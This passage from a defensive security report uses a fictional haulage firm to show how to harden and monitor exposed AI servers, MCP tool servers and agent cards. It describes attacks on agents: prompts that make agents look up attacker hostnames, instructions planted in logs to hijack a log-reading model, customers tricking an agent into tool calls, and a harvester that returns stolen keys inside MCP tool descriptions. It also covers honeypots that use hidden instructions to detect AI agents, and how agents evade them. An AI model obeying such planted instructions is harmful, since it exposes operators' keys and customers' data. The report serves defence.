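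According to MLflow's *Security Configuration*, that list covers the local machine and private addresses by default. MLflow checks the hostname in each request against the list, but the sender can write any hostname, so the list does not provide access control. The check is useful mainly against malicious web pages that try to reach an internal server through an employee's browser. It is unavailable when the operator runs MLflow on either of two alternative web servers.

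Changing vLLM's main address may not be enough, because PyTorch can open a second listener. The vLLM project recommends a firewall that blocks all incoming connections except those to the main port. vLLM also has an optional interface on a separate port, which should never be public because it has no login or encryption and lets a caller run or pause the model.

Making the tool server private blocks every legitimate connection from outside. Tarnbeck's remote engineers would need a VPN, an encrypted connection into the company network. An outside monitoring service would report that the server was down, and an agent hosted on another company's platform could no longer reach it. Someone can check the change by trying to connect from a phone on a mobile network, over both IPv4 and IPv6, because firewalls often have separate rules for each.

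A private address doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the network, or a hijacked agent that runs there, so internal services need authentication too.

### Requiring authentication

The products that Tarnbeck uses differ in what they protect by default and what a login adds.

| Product | Default | What the operator can add | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Local machine only, no login | A proxy that checks logins | Anyone who can reach Ollama's own port avoids the proxy |
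| vLLM | No key | An access key | The key covers only some addresses |
| MLflow | Local machine only, no login | Usernames and passwords | Every user can read every model until the operator changes a setting |
| Qdrant | All networks, no key | A full or read-only key | The key travels in readable form unless the operator turns on encryption |
| MCP tool server | The protocol leaves authorisation optional | OAuth login | The server has to check each token correctly |

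The gap in what vLLM's key protects is more serious than leaked metadata, because some of the unprotected addresses let a caller pause the model, cancel other users' requests or change the model's weights. vLLM therefore warns operators not to rely on the key alone.

MLflow requires a login only when the server is started with an extra option, so restarting it without that option turns the login off. MLflow also gives every user read access by default, according to its *Authentication with Username and Password*. If Tarnbeck changes the default to no access and grants permissions individually, searches will return only the models that each user may read. Tarnbeck should also replace the administrator's initial password immediately, because the manual includes it and MLflow doesn't limit login attempts.

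A login also needs an encrypted connection. Hou and colleagues found that over 40% of the public services they collected used unencrypted HTTP. If one of these services added a password, users would send it across the internet in readable form.

Authentication breaks scripts and health checks that have no credentials, and some older clients have no place to enter any. A single shared key is the quickest fix, but the logs can't show who made a request, and Tarnbeck has to replace the key everywhere when one engineer leaves. Keys for Ollama's cloud service also don't expire, so someone has to remember to revoke them when they are no longer needed.

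### Passing only the needed requests

vLLM recommends putting a gateway or similar proxy in front of the server, with an allowlist that names the permitted addresses and blocks everything else. Tarnbeck's agent sends chat requests and nothing more, so its gateway could pass that one address and block the version number, the load figures and the pause control.

A list of forbidden addresses goes out of date whenever an upgrade adds new addresses. vLLM plugins can also add addresses anywhere on the server, including outside the areas that the access key protects. An allowlist blocks new addresses until someone approves them.

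The inference server must accept connections only from the gateway, or callers can bypass the gateway. If the gateway filters MCP calls by the tool name in their headers, the tool server should check that the header matches the message. Otherwise, a caller could name a permitted tool in the header and a forbidden one in the message.

Allowlists break clients in ways that are hard to diagnose. A chat program may request the model list when it starts and show only "connection failed" if the gateway blocks that request. An upgrade may move a feature to an address that isn't on the allowlist. Tarnbeck could first log what the allowlist would block, as with its agent registry, and turn on blocking once the log contains no requests that staff need.

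### Trimming what remains

The table lists the main fields that are still visible to outsiders or to more employees than necessary after these measures.

| Field | Who needs it | What it reveals | Less revealing alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | Staff who install updates, and some clients | Which published flaws may apply | Show it only on an internal address |
| Model name and file path | Clients, which have to name a model in each request | The base model, and project or user names | A neutral alias such as "assistant-1", with no path |
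| Model list | Developers, and some chat programs | Every installed model, including abandoned tests | List only the models that the caller's key can use |
| Interactive API documentation | Developers | Every call the server accepts, with its inputs | Keep a copy on an internal site and turn it off on the live server |
| Performance metrics | Monitoring programs | How busy the server is, and when it is idle | A separate port that only the monitoring system can reach |
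| Error traces | Engineers who fix faults | File paths, libraries and fragments of code | A short message with a reference number, and the full trace in a private log |
| Certificate hostname | Clients, to confirm that they have reached the right server | That the server exists, and often its purpose | A neutral hostname, a wildcard certificate, or a private authority for internal servers |
| Tool catalogue | The agent's model and its client | Actions, internal names and approval rules | List only the tools this caller may use, in plain descriptions |
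| Agent description | Other agents that may delegate work to it | Skills, and sometimes internal addresses | A short public version, and a fuller one after login |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | The model | Business rules and internal names | Leave out secrets, and enforce limits in software |

Some of these alternatives, such as giving a model an alias on an Ollama server, hide less than they seem to. The model list that Hou and colleagues reproduce also gives each model's family and a hash that a stranger could compare with a public model's hash, so Tarnbeck would have to protect the whole list.

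A wildcard certificate uses one key for many servers, so an intruder who steals the key from a test machine could impersonate all of them. A neutral hostname avoids this risk, but neither measure removes names already in the public logs.

Error traces are the easiest field to remove, since customers can't use them. Hou and colleagues reproduce a ComfyUI job history in which a trace includes a path in the administrator's home folder, which suggests the program was running with full rights over the machine. A reference number in place of the trace still lets an engineer find the details, provided the log keeps them long enough.

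Operators may also have turned on settings that disclose more. vLLM has an optional address that returns the chat templates it uses to assemble prompts. It also has a development mode that returns the server's detailed configuration and lets callers run internal commands, so the vLLM project says never to use that mode in production.

### Who can list tools and who can call them

A company whose customers connect their own agents can leave its tool list open and require a login only for calls, so that customers can see what the server offers before they arrange access. For internal tools, a protected list makes more sense because every legitimate caller already has an account and the descriptions contain names like "hr_copy". Protecting the list has few drawbacks in that case, though it breaks directories and test programs that read tool lists without logging in.

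One server can show staff more tools than customers. MCP tool lists stopped varying by connection in July 2026, so the server should use the credentials in each request to decide which tools to list.

Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on the OAuth login described earlier. The protocol requires the client to send its token with every request, and the tool server to check that the token was issued for it. This check prevents someone from using a token for Tarnbeck's calendar at its booking server. Each token also has scopes, which state what its holder may do. A token might let a program look up a consignment but not change a delivery date. If the program tries to change one anyway, the server should refuse and name the missing scope.

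Scope names can also disclose information. The first refusal, which any stranger can trigger, may name the scopes a caller needs, and the public metadata document it points to may list more. A scope called "hr_copy:read" would reveal the staff records again, while "records:read" would not. Under the protocol, the published list is meant to cover only basic functions, and clients request other scopes as they need them.

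For A2A, the protocol behind Agent Cards, *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) advises returning the same error for a task that does not exist as for one the caller is not allowed to see. Otherwise, a stranger could learn which tasks exist by trying identifiers. MCP refusals that name a missing scope conflict with this advice because they confirm that the tool exists. That is reasonable for a logged-in colleague who needs access. For strangers, a general refusal before the server looks up the tool would satisfy both MCP and the A2A advice.

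### Public and private agent descriptions

In A2A, an agent can publish a short Agent Card for everyone and an extended card that only authenticated callers receive. The protocol's *agent discovery* guide recommends the extended card for sensitive details. It also suggests restricting who can fetch a card at all, such as by network address or login. An older version of *agent discovery* strongly discourages putting plain-text secrets in any card.

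Tarnbeck's public card could state that its agent answers delivery questions and accepts date changes from customers. Its extended card could add the insurer's claims process for the insurer's own agent. An outside agent that reads only the public card might never find out that Tarnbeck can handle a claim, so the company would have to tell its partners that the extended card exists.

A service that supports an extended card may still show the public everything on it. Vectara, which sells AI agents, says in its *A2A Protocol* documentation that the card for authenticated callers is identical to the public one. That is fine if the public card is harmless, but an operator who assumes the software splits the information automatically could publish everything.

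More selective methods are at an early stage. *SD Agent*, a draft on the website of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposed cards that reveal individual capabilities only to chosen readers. The draft is inactive and a newer one has replaced it, so Tarnbeck would do better to use two ordinary cards for now.

### Narrow credentials and secrets in files

Limiting what the tool server can do is more important than rewriting its descriptions. Wiz points out that a malicious tool call looks almost the same to the backend as a legitimate one, because both use the server's stored credentials. The backend records no failed login and triggers no alert. Wiz therefore recommends giving a tool server only the permissions it needs.

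If Tarnbeck's query tool used an account that can only read tariffs, it could not read the claims and staff records, even if a stranger called the tool or a customer tricked the agent. Tarnbeck could go further and replace the tool with one that takes a route and a weight and returns a price. Analysts could then no longer ask unplanned questions through the chat page, so they would need a separate tool with their own logins.

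An instruction such as "Please only read, never write" is no substitute for restricting the database account. MCP also lets a server label tools as read-only or destructive, which helps a client decide when to ask the user for confirmation but doesn't restrict the account.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server may accept only tokens meant for itself and may not pass on others. It therefore cannot forward each user's token to the backend for the database to apply that user's permissions. Tarnbeck's server needs a separate credential for the booking database, and it must itself check that a customer is changing their own delivery.

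Configuration files should contain the name of a credential, while its value stays in a secrets manager, a service that stores keys and releases them to approved programs. The program fetches the key when it starts, so an engineer can share the file without sharing the key, but the program won't start if the secrets manager is down. Default setups often don't follow this practice. For example, MLflow can save a user's password in an unencrypted file protected only by the computer's file permissions. Ollama advises keeping its keys out of source control and out of code that runs in a browser, where any visitor could read them.

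The system prompt should be treated the same way. A customer may persuade the agent to repeat it, so it should never contain a password. It also should not be the only place where a rule exists. For example, if moves of more than three days need a supervisor, the booking software has to enforce that.

### Is hiding metadata only obscurity?

Security engineers often dismiss hiding version numbers and using neutral hostnames as "security through obscurity". The objection goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, Tarnbeck's vLLM server should be safe even if its version number is public.

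The objection is right about what makes a server secure, but it doesn't show that hiding metadata is useless. It also applies only to the measures above that depend on secrecy, such as hiding a version number, which stops helping once an attacker learns the version. A login and a database account with limited permissions protect Tarnbeck even if an attacker knows about them.

Suppose 10,000 servers run the same program, and 500 of them have a release with a newly published flaw. If the servers all show their versions, an attacker can go straight to the 500. Otherwise the attacker has to try all 10,000, which at one attempt per second takes nearly three hours instead of about eight minutes. That delay could matter, since the attacks on MLflow in August began within hours of the flaw getting its catalogue number. But it helps only operators who install the update in time, and an attacker who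 splits the work among 20 machines can still finish in about eight minutes.

The delay is longer when each attempt needs preparation or a person's attention. Without version numbers, the attacker's agent that Unit 42 described would have had to try about 40 n8n servers instead of three, or find another way to narrow the list. Each failed attack could also have left a log entry.

Some of the benefit comes from diverting attackers to other operators. If only Tarnbeck hides its version, an attacker in a hurry may start with servers known to be vulnerable. This advantage shrinks as more companies hide theirs.

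Attackers can also get around a missing version number. They can attack every server without checking its version, or infer the version from the server's behaviour. A server that supports a feature introduced in a particular release must be running that release or a later one. Internet indexes may also still list the number from before the operator removed it. Hou and colleagues measured how many servers disclosed their versions, but they didn't test whether hiding the versions reduced attacks. A direct test would compare attacks on matched servers with and without the number.

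Hiding versions is therefore worth doing if it takes one setting and breaks nothing, but not if it takes a week that Tarnbeck could spend on updates or logins. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, hiding hostnames worked better than requiring a login only when it made discovery very unlikely.

### Identifying a model from its answers

A model's name is even harder to hide than a version number, because the model has to answer questions. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet". Most models give similar answers, but each also has some unusual answers that it repeats. For example, one may answer "petrichor" where most answer "lavender".

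Parikh asked 94 models up to 96 such questions, eight times each in most cases, and counted the answers. To identify an unknown model, a program compares its answers with each model's counts. For an answer a to question c, the score of model m increases by

log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 × V)]

where n is the number of times model m gave that answer, N is the number of times it answered the question, and V is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. The program adds up the scores for all the questions and picks the model with the highest total. The 0.1 prevents one unfamiliar answer from ruling a model out.

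Suppose model A answered "petrichor" six times out of eight, model B never did, and V is 20. The fraction is 6.1 / 10 = 0.61 for A and 0.1 / 10 = 0.01 for B. If the unknown model answers "petrichor", that answer makes A 61 times as likely as B. A second answer that favored A equally would raise the ratio to 3,721, assuming the answers are independent.

| Questions asked | Correct with one answer each | Correct with two answers each |
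|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Guessing at random would be right 1.1% of the time. The profiles also worked on another company's servers, where the program identified all ten models that Parikh tested under code names. A system prompt made identification harder but did not prevent it. With 31 questions asked twice each, accuracy fell from 98% to 89% with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and to 86% with a short invented persona. Asking each question four times raised those two figures to 94% and 91%.

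These results may overstate how easily a stranger could identify the model behind Tarnbeck's chat page. Parikh's system prompts were one line long and didn't restrict the topic, whereas a haulage company's assistant might refuse to name a poet. The method also always picks one of the models in its collection, and Tarnbeck's adapted model isn't among them. It might pick the open model that Tarnbeck started from, which an attacker would need to practise in private. In a possible case of this, Parikh found that the closest match to Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was an open Qwen model. Parikh cautions that similar answers don't prove that one model derives from the other.

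Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tests the narrower question of whether a service runs the model it claims to run. The method compares answers to ten simple tasks, such as picking a random number, in four languages. Across 165 models, it had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at that setting it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine matches and accepts the same share of false ones. A shorter test of about 120 requests had an equal error rate of 10.6%. Collecting the full set of answers cost about $0.21 per model, so price would not deter an attacker. Bruckner's requests included a fixed system prompt and turned off optional reasoning, which a visitor to Tarnbeck's chat page couldn't do.

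Token counts are a less reliable clue to a model's family. Many services report how many tokens, or pieces of text, a prompt contains, and models from the same family often split text in the same way. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) found that a test based on these counts was perfect on the examples used to develop it. On new examples, the test could assess only half the cases, and among those it detected only half of the true family matches.

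Token counts reveal whether an operator has added hidden text. Through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Parikh sent the question "What is today's date?" to a range of models. The reported count was 12 tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. The extra amount was the same for every message, which suggests a long fixed instruction, although its contents remained hidden. Tarnbeck's chat page doesn't need token counts, so the gateway can remove them there, but customers who pay by the token need them to check their bills.

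### What the measures cost

Clients break most often when an operator changes many fields at once. A program may use the version number to decide which features to request, or refuse an alias because it expects a particular model name. Even planned changes can cause a lot of work. For the July 2026 release of MCP, its makers had to publish migration notes for developers whose programs relied on the old opening exchange. Tarnbeck should change one field at a time and record each change in its inventory.

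Audits also become harder. Tarnbeck's external scanner can no longer read a version number to check that an update worked, so it needs authenticated access to that information. Researchers outside the company often identify the owner of an exposed server from its certificate or model names, and without these they may not know whom to warn. A published security contact helps if they can at least recognise the company.

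The hardest conflict is with openness about which model is in use. Customers may want to know which model handles their claims, and a company that pays for a particular model has good reason to check that it is getting that model. Tarnbeck could name the base model on a public page and still use an alias on its servers. This would give up some secrecy, but Parikh's results suggest that the secrecy was weak anyway.

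However, a published model name doesn't prove which model is running. Parikh tested 96 services offered through OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to run. One sold as Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4, a different company's model. One of the other three may have differed only in its reasoning settings, and two remain unexplained. The audit cost $7.20. Customers can run this check only if the service answers ordinary one-word questions, so an operator that blocks such questions to hide its model also prevents customers from verifying that they are getting the model they are paying for.

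## Detecting discovery traffic

Strangers will keep sending requests to Tarnbeck's servers no matter how little information those servers expose, and the company's logs will record the requests. An entry's meaning depends on which server received the request, and it is easiest to interpret when that server runs no AI software.

### A web host with no AI services

Santander Pelaez (2026) wrote *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks across the internet. Santander Pelaez examined 14 days of logs from one small web host that served a WordPress site, a devotional site and a few other low-traffic sites. Most of the unwanted requests were of kinds long familiar, but about 200 were probes for AI systems that the host didn't have.

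MCP handshakes, the messages that open a session in older versions of the protocol, came from 49 addresses, more than any other kind of probe. They were correctly formed and named a real version of MCP. Other requests were for the configuration files of coding assistants, at the exact locations where current products keep them. For files that would contain credentials, the scanner checked only whether the file existed, which saves bandwidth when scanning a very large number of hosts. The remaining requests were for a list of models, in Ollama's or OpenAI's format.

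Santander Pelaez concludes that more than one researcher sent the handshakes. The 49 addresses are weak evidence for this, since one operator can rent 49 machines. Some handshakes may have come from companies like Censys, which had started MCP scans in April. The logs are better evidence that scanners now try these requests on hosts with no visible connection to AI.

An MCP handshake is a strong signal of reconnaissance on this host, where almost nobody has a legitimate reason to send one, but a weak signal on Tarnbeck's tool server, where the company's own agent sends the same message. Two hundred requests in two weeks is about 14 a day, few enough for a person to read. If Tarnbeck's agent opened 5,000 connections a day, 14 handshakes from strangers would be less than 0.3% of the total and would look much like the rest.

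A detection rule can also go out of date. A rule that looks only for handshakes would miss a scanner that uses the July 2026 version of MCP, which has no handshake.

### What honeypots record

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to record who contacts it and what they do. It has no legitimate users, so, like the small web host, it has no normal traffic to confuse the results. Because it responds to visitors, it can also record what they do after the first contact.

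GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them (88%) in 11 days. Their requests named at least 73 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GreyNoise thinks the operators were looking for misconfigured gateways that would give them free access to those models. The prompts were harmless, and the two most common were "hi" and a question about how many states the United States has.

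Although the questions in this campaign were harmless, GreyNoise attributes it to a professional attacker, mainly because the two addresses had a history of trying to exploit more than 200 known flaws. In a second campaign, 62 addresses tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers, and GreyNoise judged that security researchers were probably responsible. Tarnbeck could not have reached the first conclusion from its own logs, because it depended on what the addresses had done elsewhere.

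*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a more detailed study, unrelated to Censys's similarly named post. The researchers built a honeypot, Ollure, that imitates Ollama without running a model. They put two copies on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one copy gave fixed replies, while the other remembered each visitor's earlier requests and could repeat a phrase or solve simple sums. Both versions waited about as long as a real Ollama server would before answering.

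In 84 days, from late June to September 2026, the four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

| Request | Times received | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| List of models, Ollama's format | 102,795 | 979 |
| List of models, OpenAI's format | 60,949 | 203 |
| Generate text | 52,994 | 1,013 |
| Software version | 42,783 | 515 |
| Models running at the time | 16,477 | 348 |
| Details of a model | 4,408 | 128 |
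| Download a model | 3,832 | 45 |
| Home page | 3,429 | 1,072 |
| Chat | 2,841 | 174 |
| Convert text to vectors | 228 | 9 |
| Create a model | 121 | 16 |
| Upload a model | 24 | 12 |
| Delete a model | 6 | 5 |

Requests for information about the server or its models made up 79.36% of the total. Attempts to change something were rare but included downloads of models with their safety refusals removed and an attempt to install a cryptocurrency miner.

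The number of addresses is more informative than the number of requests, because a few addresses sent far more requests than the rest. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of all the traffic, while a typical address sent a decoy two or three. In total, 1,013 addresses, or 36%, sent test prompts asking a decoy to generate text. Most of these prompts were simple sums, which quickly show whether a working model is answering.

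Fewer than half of the addresses ever requested the home page. Elzer and colleagues suggest that some visitors had already found the decoys in an index such as Shodan. If so, those visitors carried out the first stage of their reconnaissance in the index rather than on the decoys, and an operator who waits for a complete sequence of requests may respond too late.

Of the 2,793 addresses, 65.38% contacted only one of the four decoys and 8.27% contacted all four. Scanning groups that spread their work over many addresses would produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, a blocklist made from one server's visitors would probably miss many of the visitors to another.

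Honeypot results also go out of date quickly. In autumn 2025 GreyNoise set up three kinds of decoy MCP server: one open to everyone, one that required a key, and one that imitated a developer's machine with a key left exposed. Scanners found every decoy within days, but none sent an attack specific to MCP. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) points out that the experiment left out servers whose code is on GitHub, which an attacker could find without scanning.

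By January 2026, Cohen and Fogel (2026) had recorded a reconnaissance campaign aimed at MCP servers in a 40-day honeypot study for Pillar Security. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises a study of an open MCP decoy that ran from May to July. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them used the protocol, and 24 went on to exploit it. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. The summary doesn't name the researchers or explain how they distinguished use from exploitation, so these figures need confirmation.

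### InferD and a captured credential harvester

A honeypot that does what visitors ask can help them attack someone else. Hammouchi and Lenzini therefore built InferD to never carry out a request. It runs no model, tool or submitted code. It imitates 14 services, including Ollama, Qdrant and an MCP server, with prewritten replies, and varies a few details such as token counts so that repeated requests don't return identical text. As a second safeguard, the operating system blocks every new outbound connection from the account that runs the decoys, so a bug in one of them couldn't turn it into a relay.

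InferD's drawback is that it can't reason. A visitor can tell that no model is answering by asking for a sum or by noticing that replies come back too fast. Hammouchi and Lenzini accept this limitation, but it biases their data, because the visitors who test for a decoy and leave are probably among the most capable.

InferD ran on one server for eight weeks and received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one request. Ollure's visitors were more persistent, perhaps because it listened only on Ollama's usual port, while InferD also used ports that attract general web scanners.

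The most important find was a program for stealing credentials, which three IP addresses sent to the imitation LiteLLM gateway in 601 requests. LiteLLM has a feature that tests a tool server by starting it, and on a real gateway it could have run the program. The program would have searched the machine's settings and configuration files for keys to AI and cloud services, then used the machine's cloud identity to look inside the company's secrets managers. A second version arrived three days later with support for more cloud systems, so someone was still developing it.

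The program would have returned the stolen keys in the description of a fake tool, inside an otherwise valid MCP reply. Monitoring for unusual outbound connections would miss this because the data leaves in the response to the attacker's own request. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports the same method in attacks on its decoy LiteLLM gateways. Two independent sightings suggest that defenders should check their gateways' responses as well as their outbound connections.

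### What to log

An ordinary web log records the address a client requested but not the message body. On an MCP server, this leaves out most of the useful information, because listing the tools and calling one can use the same address. Tarnbeck could record the message fields that distinguish these requests at its gateway and tool server.

| Field | What it shows | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| True source address | Which requests came from the same place | Container software can replace it with an internal address |
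| Client fingerprint | Which requests came from the same software | Unrelated people may use the same popular scanner |
| Type of request, with the MCP method and tool name | Whether the caller listed tools or called one | Older MCP clients put these only in the message body |
| Name of the credential | Which known client made the request | Never log the key itself |
| Result and size of the reply | Whether the caller received anything | A small reply can still contain a key |
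| Model name and short prompts | Test prompts, and guesses at model names | Customers' messages may contain personal data |
| Outbound connections and hostname lookups | Whether a request made the server contact a stranger | Someone has to know which contacts are normal |

Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that the standard network setup for containers, the packages in which many AI tools run, can cause logs to record every visitor under the same internal address. The problem causes no error message, so the log looks complete until someone tries to trace an attack.

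Fingerprints help link traffic from a scanner that uses many addresses. In the campaign that GreyNoise attributed to researchers, one fingerprint appeared in 99% of the attacks, which came from 62 addresses in 27 countries. Grouping the attacks by address would have made them look like 62 separate campaigns.

The last row matters because some tests succeed without a visible reply. According to Wiz, attackers sent prompts designed to make an agent look up a unique hostname they controlled. From the lookup, they could tell that the agent could run commands, even if its written answer didn't reveal this. Tarnbeck's record of hostname lookups would show such a lookup, and might be the only evidence of it.

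An attacker can put instructions in a request, and a language model that reads the logs may follow them while summarising the day's traffic. Yáñez and Tobón built *HIVE-AI*, a honeypot framework, largely around this problem. As Elzer and colleagues describe it, HIVE-AI imitates five AI services and uses a model to analyse the results while defending that model against such instructions. In 20 days at one site, it collected 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses. Tarnbeck could reduce the danger by giving its log-reading model no tools and no authority to close an alert.

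### Sequences that matter

A request for a version number could come from a monitoring program, a curious engineer or a scanner. The requests that follow often give a better idea of its purpose. Zenity Labs, using honeypot data from February to June 2026, describes a typical order in which the scanner first checks that the server is running and asks for its version, then finds out which models it has, and finally tests what those models can do.

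Suppose an unknown source requests the version of Tarnbeck's trial server at 02:14. Four seconds later it requests the model list, then sends "hi" to each of the three models listed and stops. An engineer's chat program might begin with the same two requests, but it would normally then send longer, varied prompts to one model.

Several patterns are more suspicious than the basic sequence:

- The same short prompt goes to every model. One address in Zenity's data sent "Hi" to eight models exactly 2,619 times each.
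- One source tries many keys. Another address in the same data tried 40 keys, including a well-known default, while sending "hello" to 31 models.
- A client asks for models that the server has never had.
- A visitor requests the configuration files of several different coding assistants.
- A caller lists the tools and then tries each one, without the pauses or repeated use of a few tools that real work produces.

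Requests with a valid key need the same attention. Wiz saw attackers log in to gateways with the default key and ask the model for its name, which would help them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use up its quota or move on. A rule that examines only refused or anonymous requests would miss these prompts.

A slow scanner can also avoid sequence rules. Ollure treats requests as one session if they share an address and a client name and arrive no more than 30 minutes apart. This works well for fast scanners, but a scanner that requests the version on Monday and the model list on Thursday would appear as two harmless sessions. Keeping a daily summary for each source over several weeks would catch this using less storage than keeping every request for longer, unless the source changes its address between requests.

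### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 sources contact Tarnbeck's public gateway in a week and ten of them are hostile. A detector catches 90% of the hostile sources and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags nine hostile sources and about 20 harmless ones (2% of 990), so only nine of the 29 alarms, or 31%, are correct. In general, let p be the share of sources that are hostile, s the share of hostile sources that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. The chance that a flagged source is hostile is

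p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Sources flagged | Hostile share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 29 | 31% |
| The detector catches every hostile source | 30 | 34% |
| It wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 11 | 82% |
| Only one source in 1,000 is hostile | 21 | 4% |
| A host with no AI services, where 40 of 50 sources are hostile | 36 | 99% |

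Reducing false alarms changes the result far more than catching the last hostile source, which hardly affects it. The bottom row shows why the small web host's logs were so easy to interpret. The detector is the same as in the first row, but few harmless sources send AI requests to that host.

Requiring two signals before raising an alarm works best when their errors are independent, which they rarely are in practice. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent, the two together would flag about eight hostile sources and fewer than one harmless one. But a new chat program that requests the version will usually request the model list too, so it triggers both tests.

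Research scanners also cause false alarms, because they deliberately do what the detector looks for. Suppose 30 of the 990 harmless sources are research scanners and the detector flags all of them, along with 2% of the rest. It now raises about 58 alarms, and only 15% are correct.

Tarnbeck can remove many of these by checking the source against the networks that companies like Censys and Shodan use. The rest are harder to classify. Zenity acknowledges that researchers use the same techniques as attackers but concludes that the traffic it observed was mostly malicious. One reason it gives is that threat-intelligence services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. This evidence may be partly circular, since such services can flag an address just for scanning a lot.

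Tarnbeck should give an alarm lower priority for coming from a research scanner only if the scanner received nothing that was meant to be private. If Censys's scanner reads the list of staff tools from a server that Tarnbeck thought was behind a firewall, Censys has done no harm, but its customers may soon be able to find the server. Tarnbeck can therefore sort the 29 alarms by the result of each request. It should first examine sources that received a model list, a tool list or an answer, and can leave those that were refused until later.

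### Planted credentials

A planted credential is a fake key that raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. It raises fewer alarms than a log rule because scanning alone doesn't trigger it; someone has to find the key and try it. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that planted credentials are hard for attackers to recognise, since the only way to test one is to use it.

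longform.social gives a timeline of one theft. A visitor read a honeypot's settings file, which contained planted keys for Amazon's cloud, at 18:57:32. A second machine on the same network tried a key less than 50 seconds later. The owner received an alert almost immediately, but a real key in the same file would have been in the attacker's hands for nearly a minute by then. A planted key can show that someone is reading a file, but it can't protect the real keys beside it.

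InferD recorded no use of its planted credentials in eight weeks. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this mainly to not having circulated the keys where thieves look for them. With the open MCP decoy that OffSeq summarises, by contrast, attackers used three stolen credentials on a live Amazon account, in two cases to run AI models at the owner's expense. Where an operator puts a key probably matters more than how realistic it looks.

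Tarnbeck could put one fake key in an old configuration file, another in a private code repository and a third in the settings of its tool server. Each key should be different, so that an alarm shows which place someone has read. None should give access to anything. Tarnbeck should record the keys in a restricted field of its inventory, or an engineer who finds one may report it as a leak or try to use it.

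A decoy on the public internet will produce false alarms because research scanners visit everything. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that honeypots in general produce almost no false alarms because they have no legitimate users. That is more accurate for a decoy inside Tarnbeck's network, although the company's own inventory scanner will find that one too. A decoy tool in an agent's catalogue would produce even more false alarms, because the model might call it by mistake while helping a customer.

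### Can a defender tell an AI agent from a script?

Unlike Anthropic in the GTG-1002 case, a target sees only the requests, which may look the same whether an agent or a script sent them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the problem to become harder because agents can vary their behaviour between attempts, and attackers can split a campaign among several companies' models so that no provider sees all of it. Companies are also deploying agents for routine computer administration, and a hostile agent can use the same tools.

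In the best-known attempt to measure hostile agents, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, added hidden instructions to the text displayed by an existing decoy for remote logins. A script ignores these instructions and a person is unlikely to obey them, but a language model might. Palisade also measures response time, because an agent replies to new text much faster than a person can. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the decoy had recorded over 21 million connection attempts and 14 possible agents, and that both tests confirmed three of those agents.

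Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that autonomous hacking agents were not yet a significant force. Their result supports this only for ordinary servers that attract mostly opportunistic attacks. They also measured agents as a share of connection attempts, so a single botnet that tries thousands of passwords makes agents look rarer. The tests would also have missed some agents. An agent that writes a script to make the connections looks like a script. The first test misses agents that ignore the hidden instructions, and it may become less sensitive as developers train models to resist such instructions. An agent can defeat the timing test by waiting a few seconds before each reply.

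Tarnbeck shouldn't add hidden instructions to its public services, because a customer's agent might read and follow them. A less risky approach is to identify the agents it trusts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that operators of critical infrastructure ask agents to carry a cryptographic credential that identifies them in every interaction. An attacker's agent could leave it out, so the credential would mainly help a defender set aside known agents and concentrate on the rest.

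For most operators, whether the traffic came from a person, a script or an agent has little effect on what to do next. If a stranger has read Tarnbeck's tool list, the company needs to restrict the server and replace any exposed keys in all three cases. The distinction matters more to researchers and governments, who need it to judge how common AI-run attacks have become.

### When misuse looks like normal use

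An open tool server is the hardest part of Tarnbeck's deployment to monitor. The booking database provides no way to tell a stranger's call from the agent's. The tool server's own log may be little better, because a stranger who looks up a consignment sends the same kind of message as the agent and gets the same kind of reply.

Monitoring the machine itself catches some attacks. Wiz recommends watching which programs start other programs, since an AI server that suddenly opens a command line has probably been compromised, whatever flaw the attacker used. This would detect the credential harvester running on a real gateway, but not a stranger who calls find_consignment 400 times, because the tool is working as designed.

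Tarnbeck has a better check for this case, because every legitimate call to its delivery tools should begin with a customer's message on the chat page. If the gateway gives each conversation a number and the agent passes it on, the tool server can compare its calls with the gateway's records. A call without a matching conversation probably came from someone who bypassed the agent. Tarnbeck can also check the pattern of calls, since a customer usually asks about one or two consignments, while a thief may try consignment numbers in order.

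The comparison doesn't help if the stranger tricks the agent into making the calls through the chat page, because those calls have a matching conversation. It also stops working if Tarnbeck lets customers connect their own agents, whose conversations take place on other companies' systems. Tarnbeck would then need to require a login to know which customer's account had requested 400 delivery addresses.
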